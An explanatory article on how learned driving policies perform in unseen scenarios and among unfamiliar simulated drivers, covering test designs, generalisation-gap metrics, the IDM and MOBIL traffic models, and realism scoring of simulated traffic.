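# How learned driving policies perform in scenarios and among human drivers they were not trained on

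## What a learned driving policy is and what counts as unseen

A driving policy is a function from what a vehicle observes to what it does next. The observations can be camera images, or a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds, plus a map and a route. The output can be a steering angle and an acceleration, a path for the next few seconds, or a choice from a short list of manoeuvres such as "change to the left lane". A learned policy gets its parameters from training, and these are now almost always the weights of a neural network. Other policies are sets of rules that engineers write by hand. The word "planner" covers both kinds. The vehicle that a planner drives in a test is called the ego vehicle.

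No training set includes every road or every kind of driver, so researchers want to know how well a policy drives when the road, the situation or the surrounding drivers differ from those in training. Their results depend a great deal on how they set up the test.

In a highway merge, for example, a car on an on-ramp has to join a lane before the ramp ends. This is simple if drivers in the lane slow down and leave a gap, but if they close up, the car has to time its entry, match their speed and perhaps push in a little. A policy trained only among drivers who leave gaps may merge badly among drivers who don't.

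### Three ways of learning to drive

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human driving, adjusting it until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the human did.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without human examples to copy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training changes the policy's parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards over the drive, usually with less weight on later rewards. The designer decides what to reward, such as reaching the goal, and what to penalize, such as a collision. In most such studies, only the ego vehicle learns. The other vehicles are part of the environment, and a program called a traffic model controls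 how they behave.

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy drive all the vehicles, so the traffic changes as the policy does. It takes a lot of practice. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) ran it for 10¹¹ agent steps, each of which is one vehicle moving for a tenth of a second. That is roughly 300 years of driving.

All of these methods fit a policy to the conditions it was trained in, but for different reasons. A network trained by imitation learns only from situations that human drivers got into. A small mistake puts the car in a slightly unusual situation that the recordings cover less well, so the next mistake is likely to be bigger. This is usually called compounding error. For example, human drivers who merge well are rarely at the end of the ramp at walking pace, so the recordings contain few examples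 of how to recover from that position.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit any regularity in the simulated drivers that brings reward, whether or not real drivers share it. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example from a variant of the merge, in which learned policies drove cars already on the highway and a simulated human driver had to merge. Policies trained among conservative drivers did poorly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues believe this is because conservative drivers make room for the merging car anyway, so the policies learned to rely on them to do so. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

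Self-play can lead to the same problem, because a policy can exploit the habits of its copies instead of an engineer's traffic model. The policies that Distelzweig and colleagues trained almost never caused a collision with copies of themselves. Their collision rate was at least about ten times as high among simple rule-based traffic, and it did not fall steadily as training went on.

All of this happens even when training works as intended. Training does not penalize a habit that works only in the training conditions, so it does not remove the habit.

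### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, researchers give the policy moments from recorded drives and compare its plan for each one with what the human driver did, or check the plan against some rules. The car never carries out the plan, so the policy never has to plan again from where that plan would have taken it. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its actions change the situations it faces next.

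*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, distinguishes open-loop tests, which score a policy in the states the expert reached, from closed-loop tests, which score it in the states its own actions lead to. Compounding error therefore cannot appear in an open-loop test. Open-loop tests can also penalize good driving. If the recorded human merged behind a truck, a plan to merge ahead of it may count as an error even if it was safe. The recording also fixes how far the car gets along the route, so open-loop replay cannot show a policy trading progress against safety, as *WorkIng* (2026) points out for a benchmark of highway work zones.

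Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that the mean squared error of a network's outputs on recorded data correlated only weakly with its success rate when it drove (r = 0.39). Mean absolute error and two other measures correlated more strongly, at above 0.6. Newer open-loop benchmarks measure more than distance from the human's path. NAVSIM, which many groups now use, scores a four-second plan on criteria such as collisions and progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. It finds a high rank correlation of 0.90, but across only eight methods, some of which rank differently on the two benchmarks. NAVSIM's collision measure alone correlated at only 0.45.

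Even a good ranking is weak evidence of how well a policy drives in absolute terms. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM's turn samples, the plans of four leading models succeeded 86–95% of the time under a strict rule. In three closed-loop simulators, the same models passed between 9% and 68% of the turns under a more relaxed rule. For one model, they also measured how often the point two seconds ahead on its plan fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions, this happened on 2–3% of frames when the car was placed where the human had been, and on 12% when the model drove on from its own positions. Turning the car by only 4° at the junction entry, toward the side on which the model was weak, made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

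A closed-loop test also needs other vehicles, and there are two main ways to move them. One is log replay, which repeats recorded human trajectories exactly. The movements are real, but the vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle. In the merge, a replayed car will drive into the back of an ego vehicle that has just pulled in ahead of it, because that space was empty when the trajectory was recorded. Replay can also make the merge too easy, because the recorded driver may have slowed for another merging vehicle, leaving the ego vehicle a gap that it did nothing to create.

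Reactive traffic avoids this by computing each vehicle's next move from the current scene. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues, 2026) does this at every time step for all the vehicles around the ego vehicle. However, the result then depends on the traffic model. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, most benchmarks with reactive traffic use a single rule-based model whose drivers are predictable and cooperative, so a policy can look robust when it has only adapted to that kind of driver.

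Failing to react to other vehicles can greatly lower a driving score. Gao and colleagues replayed the recorded human drive as the ego vehicle in one of their simulators. The replay scored 0.88 out of 1 in scenarios with no inserted vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them, some of which steer to hit the ego vehicle. The driving was of the same kind in both cases, but the replay could not respond to vehicles that were absent when the human drove.

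### Scenarios, drivers and two meanings of "unseen"

Valiente and colleagues write a test condition as a pair (f, b), where f is the scenario (a road layout, a starting situation and a goal) and b is the behaviour of the surrounding drivers. Their study has two scenarios, merging onto a highway and exiting from it, and four kinds of traffic: aggressive, moderate, conservative, and a random mixture of the three in equal proportions. They trained policies in each of the eight resulting conditions and tested them in all eight.

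A policy trained on merging among conservative drivers, for example, faces eight tests. One repeats the training condition, three change only b, one changes only f, and three change both. If the policy does badly at exiting among aggressive drivers, that result alone cannot show whether the exit or the drivers caused the poor performance. The tests that change only b or only f can show this.

The notation leaves some things out. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader idea, the context, which is everything that distinguishes one version of an environment from another. Its driving examples include weather, lighting and road surface as well as location. The survey's formalism keeps the context the same for a whole episode. This suits roads better than drivers, because people change how they drive in the middle of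 an encounter, as Valiente and colleagues acknowledge, and a fixed b can't represent that change.

"Unseen" has at least two meanings. The test conditions may be new samples from the same distribution as the training conditions. Kirk and colleagues give the example of Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, where researchers train on 200 levels and test on the full range the generator can produce. For the merge, this would mean new starting positions and speeds from the same generator, with the same mix of drivers. The test conditions may also come from a different distribution, such as a highway full of aggressive drivers after training among conservative ones. Researchers call either kind of test zero-shot if the policy gets no further training in the new conditions.

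The line between the two is not always sharp. A policy trained in the mixed traffic, where about a third of drivers are aggressive, may never have encountered a highway where all the other drivers are aggressive. In that test, only the proportion of aggressive drivers would be new.

Many driving tests are not unseen in either sense. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) criticize benchmarks in CARLA, the most common simulator for this research, for typically testing models on scenarios that also appeared in their training. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorization. Ceresini and colleagues separate and label seen and unseen scenarios. They took 50 scenarios from a map of Parma, used 40 for both training data and the "in-distribution" test, and reserved ten from other parts of the map, including stretches of highway.

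### Measuring the loss

The generalisation gap is performance under training conditions minus performance under changed conditions. If M is a measure for which higher is better, then:

absolute gap = M(train) − M(test)

relative gap = [M(train) − M(test)] / M(train)

Kirk and colleagues use the absolute form, with M as the expected reward. Gerstenecker and colleagues report the relative form, which *BLUE* (2026) writes as 100(M_gen − M_ID)/M_ID. This formula reverses the order of subtraction, so a drop in performance appears as a negative percentage.

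The choice matters more than it might seem. Here are two invented policies that practised merging among yielding drivers:

| | Success among yielding drivers | Success among aggressive drivers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 20% |
| Policy B | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 25% |

Policy B generalises better than policy A by the absolute gap but worse by the relative gap in success rate. The relative comparison reverses if one counts failures instead. A's failure rate nearly triples, from 10% to 28%, while B's rises by only a sixth, from 60% to 70%, so A again appears more fragile. A is still the better policy in both kinds of traffic because it fails less often.

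The same reversal occurs in real results. On Fail2Drive, the success rates of two models, UniAD and HiP-AD, fell from 36.3% to 27.6% and from 70.7% to 56.7%, respectively. HiP-AD lost more percentage points (14.0 against 8.7), but UniAD lost a larger share of its original success rate (24.0% against 19.8%). The paper's headline figure, an average success-rate drop of 22.8% across seven learned models, is relative, and equals an average loss of 15 points.

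Kirk and colleagues recommend judging a policy mainly by its test performance, with the gap between training and test performance as a supplement. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and training can shrink the gap just by making the policy worse in the scenarios it trained on. The gap is still useful, they say, when predictability matters more than the best average performance, because a small gap gives some assurance that a policy will perform in a new setting roughly as it did in training.

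There is a more basic problem, which is that the new condition may simply be harder, or easier, for everybody. The planner of Ceresini and colleagues collided in 3.75% of episodes on the city roads it had practised on and in 2.75% on the unseen roads. Taken literally, it drove better where it had no experience. The researchers' own explanation is that highways have fewer tight turns and fewer close encounters. They also noticed in the videos that the car had more trouble keeping to the centre of its lane at highway speed, so there was some deterioration that the collision rate did not pick up. (The unseen test had 100 episodes, so the difference amounts to about one crash. And 2.75% of 100 is not a whole number of crashes, which leaves the exact count unclear.)

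The comparison therefore needs a reference planner that can drive in both conditions and isn't tailored to either. Suppose a rule-based planner succeeds in 95% of merges among yielding drivers and 80% among aggressive ones. Its success rate fell 15 points, so policy A's 18-point drop is only 3 points larger than the reference's. Policy B's success rate fell 5 points less than the reference's, mostly because it was already so low that it had less room to fall.

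It is hard to find a good reference for how difficult unseen scenarios are in themselves. Gerstenecker and colleagues include a rule-based planner whose combined score fell by 1.7% on the changed routes, compared with an average of 16.3% for the learned models. But this planner reads the positions of objects directly from the simulator, and its rules had been extended to cover the new situations. Its result shows that the situations can be solved, but not how hard they would be for a planner that nobody had prepared for them. Gao and colleagues use the recorded human drive as a reference, which passed 88–100% of the turns. They also compare each model's performance on turns with its performance on equally long stretches of straight road. In one simulator, four models passed 33–56% of the turns and 87–91% of the straight stretches, so the simulator is unlikely to explain all of the failures.

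### One score from several measures

So far M has been a single rate. In practice, researchers care about crashes, progress and often comfort, and they combine these into one composite score. Three forms of this score are common.

A weighted sum adds the measures up, each multiplied by a weight:

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Valiente and colleagues use a sum of this type, adding the percentage of episodes that include a crash to the percentage of the maximum distance that the vehicles failed to cover. Their sum measures error, so zero is best.

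The second form multiplies a weighted average of quality measures by gates, factors that drop to zero, or to some low value, when a condition fails:

S = g₁ × g₂ × … × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …), where the weights add up to 1

In Distelzweig and colleagues' version, the gates require the ego vehicle to reach its goal, stay on the road and avoid at-fault collisions, as the benchmark's rules define them. The average covers comfort and position in the lane. They score each drive and then take the mean, so the final score is the share of drives that pass every gate multiplied by the average quality of those drives.

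The third form starts from how much of the route the vehicle completed and multiplies that by a penalty:

S = R × P

*WorkIng* reports CARLA's Driving Score alongside its two components, R and P. R is the fraction of the route completed, and P is a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction.

These forms can disagree about very simple cases. Suppose that in one merge the ego vehicle forces its way in, causes a collision and stops after 80% of its route. In another it waits for a gap that never comes and runs out of time at 50%, without touching anyone. Take a weighted sum with equal weights for safety and progress, gates for collisions and for reaching the goal, and a collision penalty of 0.7 (all invented):

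| | Weighted sum | Gates × average | Completion × penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces its way in and crashes | 0.40 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Waits until time runs out | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

The cautious drive scores much better than the crash under the weighted sum. The two are equally worthless under the gated score, and the crash scores slightly higher when completion is multiplied by the penalty.

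## Models of human drivers used in simulation

The oldest kind of traffic model is a pair of short formulas, one for speed and one for lane changes. Newer models are neural networks that learned from recorded driving or from practice in simulation, and they produce quite different traffic from the formulas.

### Following the car ahead

Rule-based traffic usually runs on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing:

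dv/dt = a_max × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d*/d)²]

d* = d₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max × a_des))

- v is the car's speed and v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road.
- d is the gap to the car ahead, and d* is the gap the driver wants at this moment.
- Δv is the closing speed: the car's own speed minus the speed of the car ahead.
- d₀ is the minimum gap, which the driver keeps even at a standstill, and T is the time gap the driver adds to it when moving.
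- a_max is the maximum acceleration, and a_des is the braking the driver finds comfortable.
- δ is an exponent, normally 4, that controls how acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed.

On an empty road, the last term in the first formula vanishes. The car pulls away at a_max and stops accelerating when it reaches v₀. Behind another car, the last term lowers the acceleration. If the gap is half of what the driver wants, that term equals 4, and the car brakes at three times a_max or more.

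The desired gap depends strongly on the closing speed. Valiente and colleagues list the usual settings as T = 1.5 s, d₀ = 2 m, a_max = 1 m/s² and a_des = 1.5 m/s². With these settings, the desired gap for a driver at 20 m/s is 32 m behind a car at the same speed, but 73 m behind a car that is 5 m/s slower.

### Changing lanes

IDM never changes lanes. For that, simulators often add MOBIL, a model by Kesting, Treiber and Helbing whose name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change". It takes the accelerations that IDM gives in the current situation and compares them with those that IDM would give after the lane change. The driver changes lanes if two conditions hold:

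Safety: a′ₙ > −b_safe

Incentive: (a′ − a) + p × [(a′ₙ − aₙ) + (a′ₒ − aₒ)] > Δa_th

Here a is the acceleration of the car that may change lanes, aₙ that of its new follower in the target lane, and aₒ that of its old follower in the current lane. A prime marks the value after the lane change. The safety condition rules out any change that would make the new follower brake harder than b_safe. The incentive condition requires the driver's gain plus the two followers' total gain or loss, weighted by the politeness factor p, to exceed a threshold, Δa_th.

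Suppose a lane change would raise a driver's acceleration by 0.5 m/s², lower the new follower's by 0.8 and raise the old follower's by 0.1. A driver with p = 0 and no threshold changes lanes. For a driver with p = 1, the three changes total −0.2, so this driver stays in the same lane.

In a highway merge, neither IDM nor MOBIL makes highway drivers make room for a car on the ramp. IDM responds only to the car ahead in the same lane, and MOBIL's politeness term covers only the followers in the driver's current and target lanes. When simulated drivers seem to let the ramp car in, either their gaps were already large or they brake once it is in front of them.

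### Aggressive, moderate and conservative drivers

The usual settings describe one kind of driver. To get three, Valiente and colleagues changed seven of the settings and kept the desired speed at 30 m/s and δ at 4 for everyone:

| Setting | Usual | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap T | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Minimum gap d₀ | 2 m | 1 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| Maximum acceleration a_max | 1 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
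| Comfortable braking a_des | 1.5 m/s² | 12 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Politeness p | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Lane-change threshold Δa_th | 0.1 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| Braking limit for new follower b_safe | 4 m/s² | 12 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

They found these values by search. They ran the simulator with a candidate set, used a classifier to measure how aggressively the cars drove, and repeated this to build a map from values to behaviour.

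The classifier treats traffic at each moment as a network of cars and computes two quantities for each one. Closeness centrality is the number of other cars divided by the sum of the distances to them. It is high for a car in the middle of the group and changes abruptly when a car suddenly switches lanes. Degree centrality is a running count of the new cars that a vehicle has come near and that were going no faster than it was. A speeding car keeps catching up with slower ones, so its count keeps rising, while a conservative driver's count stays nearly constant. The steepest change in each quantity over a period of time measures aggressiveness.

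These settings are therefore aggressive or conservative only according to one classifier in one simulator. The search did not fit them to recorded drivers, and some are implausible. The aggressive driver's "comfortable" braking is 12 m/s², or about 1.2 g, which is more than an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. A car that sustained an acceleration of 7 m/s² would reach 100 km/h from rest in four seconds. However, the aggressive driver does not aim to go faster than the others, because all three styles have a desired speed of 30 m/s.

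Valiente and colleagues distinguish selfishness, which is about a driver's motives, from aggressiveness, which is about the effects of the driver's actions. They give the example of someone who drives cautiously purely for self-protection. But the table also links the two traits by setting politeness to zero for the aggressive style and one for the conservative style, so their simulated traffic has no drivers who are both careful and selfish.

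### What the settings mean for a merging car

In steady traffic all cars go at the same constant speed, so the closing speed and the acceleration are both zero. Solving IDM for the gap then gives:

d = (d₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a desired speed of 30 m/s, the denominator is 0.896. The aggressive driver keeps a gap of about 12 m (11/0.896), the moderate driver about 25 m, and the conservative driver about 74 m.

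A merging car has to fit into that gap and leave enough space behind it. If it enters at the same speed as the traffic, MOBIL's safety condition gives the least space it may leave in front of the new follower:

g = (d₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴ + b_safe/a_max)

In this formula b_safe belongs to the merging driver and everything else to the follower. For a merging car 5 m long whose driver has the same style as the traffic:

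| | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in steady traffic | 12.3 m | 24.6 m | 73.7 m |
| Least space behind the merging car | 6.9 m | 13.1 m | 39.4 m |
| Room left over in front of it | 0.3 m | 6.4 m | 29.3 m |

Among conservative drivers, the merging car can mistime its move by more than a second and still fit. Among aggressive drivers, it has about 30 cm to spare, and only if its own driver is willing to make another car brake at 12 m/s². A moderate driver, who would make another car brake at no more than 6 m/s², would need 8.5 m behind the car and 13.5 m in total, which is longer than the gap. MOBIL then forbids the merge, and the car continues along the ramp until a large enough gap opens or another driver makes room.

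Real traffic is never this even, so a larger gap will sometimes come along. But by this calculation, a merge that works with nearly any timing among conservative drivers may need another driver's help among aggressive ones. This fits Valiente and colleagues' explanation of why policies trained among conservative drivers did poorly among aggressive ones.

*HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sorted real drivers into styles using drone recordings of highway traffic. It calculated the share of time each vehicle spent at low, medium and high risk, based on its time gap to the car ahead and how quickly it was closing on that car. A clustering algorithm then put 7,776 vehicles in a normal group, 2,297 in a cautious group and 7 in an aggressive group.

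So fewer than one driver in a thousand was aggressive by this measure, compared with one in three in the mixed traffic simulated by Valiente and colleagues. Both figures could be right, because the two definitions differ and other roads may have worse drivers. But the gap suggests that traffic with one-third aggressive drivers is a stress test rather than an estimate of ordinary traffic.

Seven vehicles are also very few to learn from. Wang and colleagues inferred a reward function for each group, a set of weights under which the recorded driving would make sense. The aggressive group's weights strongly favored sideways acceleration, which is plausible. They also penalized speed more than the weights of the other two groups did, which is implausible and probably reflects the tiny sample.

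### Traffic from recordings

Log replay requires no choice of settings, but its cars cannot react to the ego vehicle, as Waymo's web page *Sim Agents* points out. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, add that log replay greatly overstates how aggressive people are, because a replayed driver never deviates from the recorded path. They think IDM is too accommodating. Even the aggressive IDM driver, who leaves almost no gap, brakes hard for any car that enters it.

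Some researchers combine recorded driving with a driver model such as IDM. In one training set-up, Wang and colleagues let the surrounding cars follow their recordings until they came too close to the ego vehicle, and then IDM took over. This prevents the most absurd collisions, but the simulated driver starts to behave differently in the middle of the encounter.

SMART, a neural network by Wu and colleagues, generates new traffic that resembles recorded driving. It works much like a language model, but it predicts pieces of movement, each half a second long. At every step it predicts the next piece for all the road users in the scene at once. The simulator moves them accordingly, and the network predicts again from where they end up. Distelzweig and colleagues use a small version with a million parameters, trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds over 570 hours of traffic in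 six US cities.

Like any model trained by imitation, SMART is prone to compounding error. Distelzweig and colleagues suspect this is why, when they had it drive the ego vehicle, it left the road in 4–7% of scenarios, more often than the other planners in most of their tests. SMART also updates its predicted movements only every half second, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m. If the ego vehicle cuts in just after a prediction, the simulated driver behind does not react until the next one.

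Imitation has another weakness for safety tests. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the network learns mostly ordinary behaviour. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, argue that a model can follow recorded paths accurately on average and still get the rare risky encounters wrong. Their own comparison at a US intersection supports this. Their model's average position error was 0.57 m and SMART's was 0.59 m, but SMART's distribution of closing speeds between two vehicles at the end of an encounter was much further from the real one.

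### Traffic from simulated practice

Self-play drivers learn to steer and brake without human recordings, so how closely they resemble human drivers depends on the reward. In BehaviorBench, a benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, they were rewarded only for reaching the goal and penalized only for colliding or leaving the road. They reach their goals but don't drive the way people do. When the self-play policy controlled the ego vehicle, it scored below 30 out of 100 on a comfort measure based on harsh acceleration and sudden changes in acceleration, while an IDM driver scored above 90.

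Reward conditioning gives self-play traffic some variety. At the start of each training episode, every car draws ten numbers at random, most of them weights in its reward, and receives them as part of its input. The network learns to drive well by whatever weights it is given. After training, researchers can fix the numbers and get a particular driver style from the same network. (The same trick can make a planner more robust, which is a different use of it.)

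Distelzweig and colleagues defined three driving styles this way. Their aggressive driver may reach its goal at up to 30 m/s, the normal one at up to 20 and the cautious one at up to 5. The collision penalty is a weight plus a tenth of the car's speed in m/s. The weight is 0.2 for the aggressive driver and 3 for the other two, so the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 1.2 for the aggressive driver and 4 for the others. This reward-conditioned aggressive driver is penalized less for crashing and may arrive faster, whereas the aggressive IDM driver of Valiente and colleagues keeps short gaps and brakes hard.

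The researchers checked the styles by using each one to control the ego vehicle among IDM traffic. The aggressive style reached its goal most often, but it was the least comfortable and collided most. The cautious style collided slightly more than the normal one. The researchers attributed this to hesitation in dense traffic.

Other behaviour is harder to defend as human. Distelzweig and colleagues show examples that include an aggressive car driving in the wrong lane and a normal car failing to complete a left turn. They regard such lapses as a useful stress test for planners. This is fair if the aim is to find weaknesses, but less so if the crash rate is read as an estimate for real roads, because real drivers may rarely create these situations.

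### Scoring how realistic the traffic is

Montali and colleagues set up the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge to compare traffic models by one measure. A model receives about one second of recorded traffic and has to simulate the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users, 32 times. The score measures how probable the real continuation was, as estimated from the 32 simulations.

It does this separately for nine quantities:

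- **movement:** speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate
- **interaction:** distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision
- **map:** distance to the road edge and road departures

For each quantity, the scoring program makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the share that falls in the same bin as the real value. It averages the logarithms of these shares over time and converts the result back, which gives their geometric mean:

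m = exp(average of log q_t)

where q_t is the share at time t. If the real speed at three moments falls into bins that hold 50%, 50% and 10% of the simulated speeds, m is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.29. One moment that the model thought unlikely costs it a good deal.

The final score is a weighted average of the nine values of m. In the 2023 rules, collisions and road departures have double weight, which Montali and colleagues say is "in the interest of promoting safety". These two quantities therefore make up 4/11 of the score, or 36%.

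BehaviorBench uses the 2024 version of the realism score, which seems to give collisions and road departures even more weight than the 2023 version. Distelzweig and colleagues report all nine component values for their reward-conditioned drivers. With the 2023 weights, the values for the aggressive style would average 0.58, but the reported score is 0.675. The published totals match, to within rounding, if collisions and road departures count for a quarter each, the two distances and time to collision for a tenth each, and the four movement quantities for a twentieth each. With those weights, half of the score depends on whether cars crash or leave the road about as often as in the recordings.

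These are the results on BehaviorBench's interactive split, 1,000 scenarios chosen for dense traffic and conflicting paths:

| Traffic model | Realism score | Movement | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Reward-conditioned, normal | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Reward-conditioned, aggressive | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
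| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Reward-conditioned, cautious | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Self-play, simple reward | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Random movement | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Recorded driving scores only 0.80 because the histograms pool values from the whole eight seconds. If a car speeds up from 5 to 15 m/s, its histogram is spread over those speeds, so no single moment gets a probability of 1, even in a perfect simulation. Random movement scores 0.41, so the useful range is about 0.4 wide. SMART's score is 85% of the way from random movement to recorded driving, IDM's is 67% and self-play's is 59%.

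SMART's lead is expected, since it is the only one of these models that learned from human driving. It is more surprising that IDM, a formula from 2000, beats a self-play policy trained for 10¹¹ steps. The low weight of the movement quantities helps IDM, which follows the centre of the lane and rarely hits anything, and that alone earns it a large part of the score. IDM also produced the same future in all 32 simulations, since its average position error and the error of its best simulation are both 7.36 m.

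The score misses some things that matter for testing planners. In BehaviorBench's version, one model drives every car in the scene, including the one that would otherwise be the ego vehicle. The score therefore measures how traffic behaves when everyone drives the same way, and provides little information about how a simulated driver responds to a policy that does something no human would do. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest testing traffic models with planners that the models' developers have not seen.

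Simulated traffic can even score higher when it reacts less. When Montali and colleagues used a forecasting model to drive the cars, it scored 0.575 with updated information about the scene every half second, but only 0.338 with updates every tenth of a second. More frequent updates probably lowered the score because each new prediction started from the errors of the last one, so more errors built up. But a simulated driver that gets updates only twice a second is also slower to respond to a merging car.

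Several entrants in the 2023 challenge filtered out simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this removes the distracted drivers found on real roads. The recordings contain few collisions, so leaving them out of the simulations hardly lowers an entrant's score.

Scores from different years are not comparable either. For 2024, Waymo smoothed the speed and acceleration estimates and changed the collision check to treat vehicles as capsules instead of boxes. For 2025, it added a measure of traffic-light violations.

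Some researchers define human-like driving as this kind of statistical match. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse calls a policy human-like if it blends in with human drivers, on the assumption that such policies are more likely to work when they have to coordinate with people. That is reasonable for a planner, but traffic for a safety test also needs to include the uncommon drivers who don't blend in.

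### Whether driver models transfer to new places

A driver model, like a driving policy, can perform worse in places it was not trained on. If researchers test a policy in a new city, and the simulated drivers there behave less like local drivers than those in the old city did, the change in the policy's score will reflect both the policy's loss of performance and the driver model's loss of realism.

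IDM's formula works on any road, but somebody has to choose its settings for each new place. Valiente and colleagues use a desired speed of 30 m/s for their highway, while BehaviorBench, which has many city streets, uses 15 m/s.

Hu and colleagues directly tested how training location affects a learned driver model, using recordings of two US intersections. The model predicts a car's next small movement from its recent path, the map and the vehicles visible to its driver. A second training stage uses reinforcement learning to correct these movements. They tested three copies of the model at one intersection. They trained the first copy there and the second only at the other intersection. They made the third by training the second for one pass through the data from the test intersection.

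They compared simulated and real encounters on five characteristics. Two describe the moment when a driver starts to adjust speed: the time to collision and the speed at which the vehicles are approaching each other. Two more describe the same things at the end of the adjustment, and the fifth is how long the adjustment takes. For each, they computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, with zero meaning identical:

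| | Trained at the test intersection | Trained elsewhere | Trained elsewhere, then one local pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, start | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| Approach speed, start | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Length of adjustment | 0.254 | 0.313 | 0.298 |
| Time to collision, end | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| Approach speed, end | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.052 |

The copy trained elsewhere did worse than the local copy on all five measures. The gap was largest for approach speed at the end of the encounter, where its divergence was more than four times the local copy's. This matters because safety tests are concerned with how an encounter ends. One training pass through local data closed about three quarters of that gap, but only about a quarter of the gaps in time to collision at the end and in the length of the adjustment.

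Hu and colleagues conclude that their model generalises well, partly because the copy trained elsewhere still beat a SMART model trained at the test intersection. That comparison is weak because their SMART model received placeholder inputs instead of map data. Their own model also has two advantages. Its inputs include where each car will end up, and its second training stage rewards it for matching the same five characteristics that the test measures. The study covers only two intersections in one country and tests transfer in one direction. It shows that a performance loss can occur and that local data can reduce it, but the size of the loss in another country is unknown.

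Wang and colleagues report that drivers trained by pure imitation reached their goal only about 30% of the time on recordings held out from training, against 91% for their best multi-agent policy. This is not a second test of this kind, because all of the recordings come from the same stretch of highway. The imitation-trained drivers failed because they recovered poorly from their own mistakes, even on a road covered in training.

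### Human models as a yardstick

A human model can also take the ego vehicle's place, to estimate what a good driver would have done. Waymo's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", estimates how soon a sober driver who never looks away would respond to a conflict and how they would then brake or steer. Waymo can put it into the same simulated conflict as its own software and compare the outcomes. This is a stricter standard than average human driving, since real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

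UN Regulation 157 uses the same idea for approving automated lane-keeping systems. It requires such a system to avoid the collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid, and provides reference driver models to show which collisions those are, for example when another car cuts in. But Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared these models with human driving and found that they do not drive like competent and careful people. Matching a reference model therefore does not show that a system matches a careful human. The standard is too lenient if the model responds later than such a person would, and stricter than the regulation's wording suggests if the model brakes earlier.

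## Merging and exiting among aggressive and conservative drivers

In a 2022 study, Valiente and colleagues used eight combinations of scenario and traffic in an early attempt to separate the effect of a new scenario from that of new drivers.

### Four automated cars and eighteen simulated humans

Each simulation has 22 cars. Four are automated and follow the same learned policy. The other 18 follow the IDM and MOBIL driving models, with aggressive, moderate or conservative settings. One of these 18, the "mission vehicle", has to join the highway from a ramp or leave it at an exit.

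The learned policy drives cars that are already on the highway, which help the mission vehicle merge or exit but never have to do so themselves. The researchers designed both scenarios so that one automated car could not provide this help alone. One has to slow down and hold back the simulated humans behind it while the others speed up to make space.

Each automated car receives the positions and relative speeds of the vehicles around it as a stack of simple images covering the last ten time steps. The cars have radio links, and the study assumes they receive accurate information, but they can't share their next actions. At each step, the policy's network estimates the total future reward for each of five actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, accelerate, decelerate or carry on. The car takes the action with the highest estimate.

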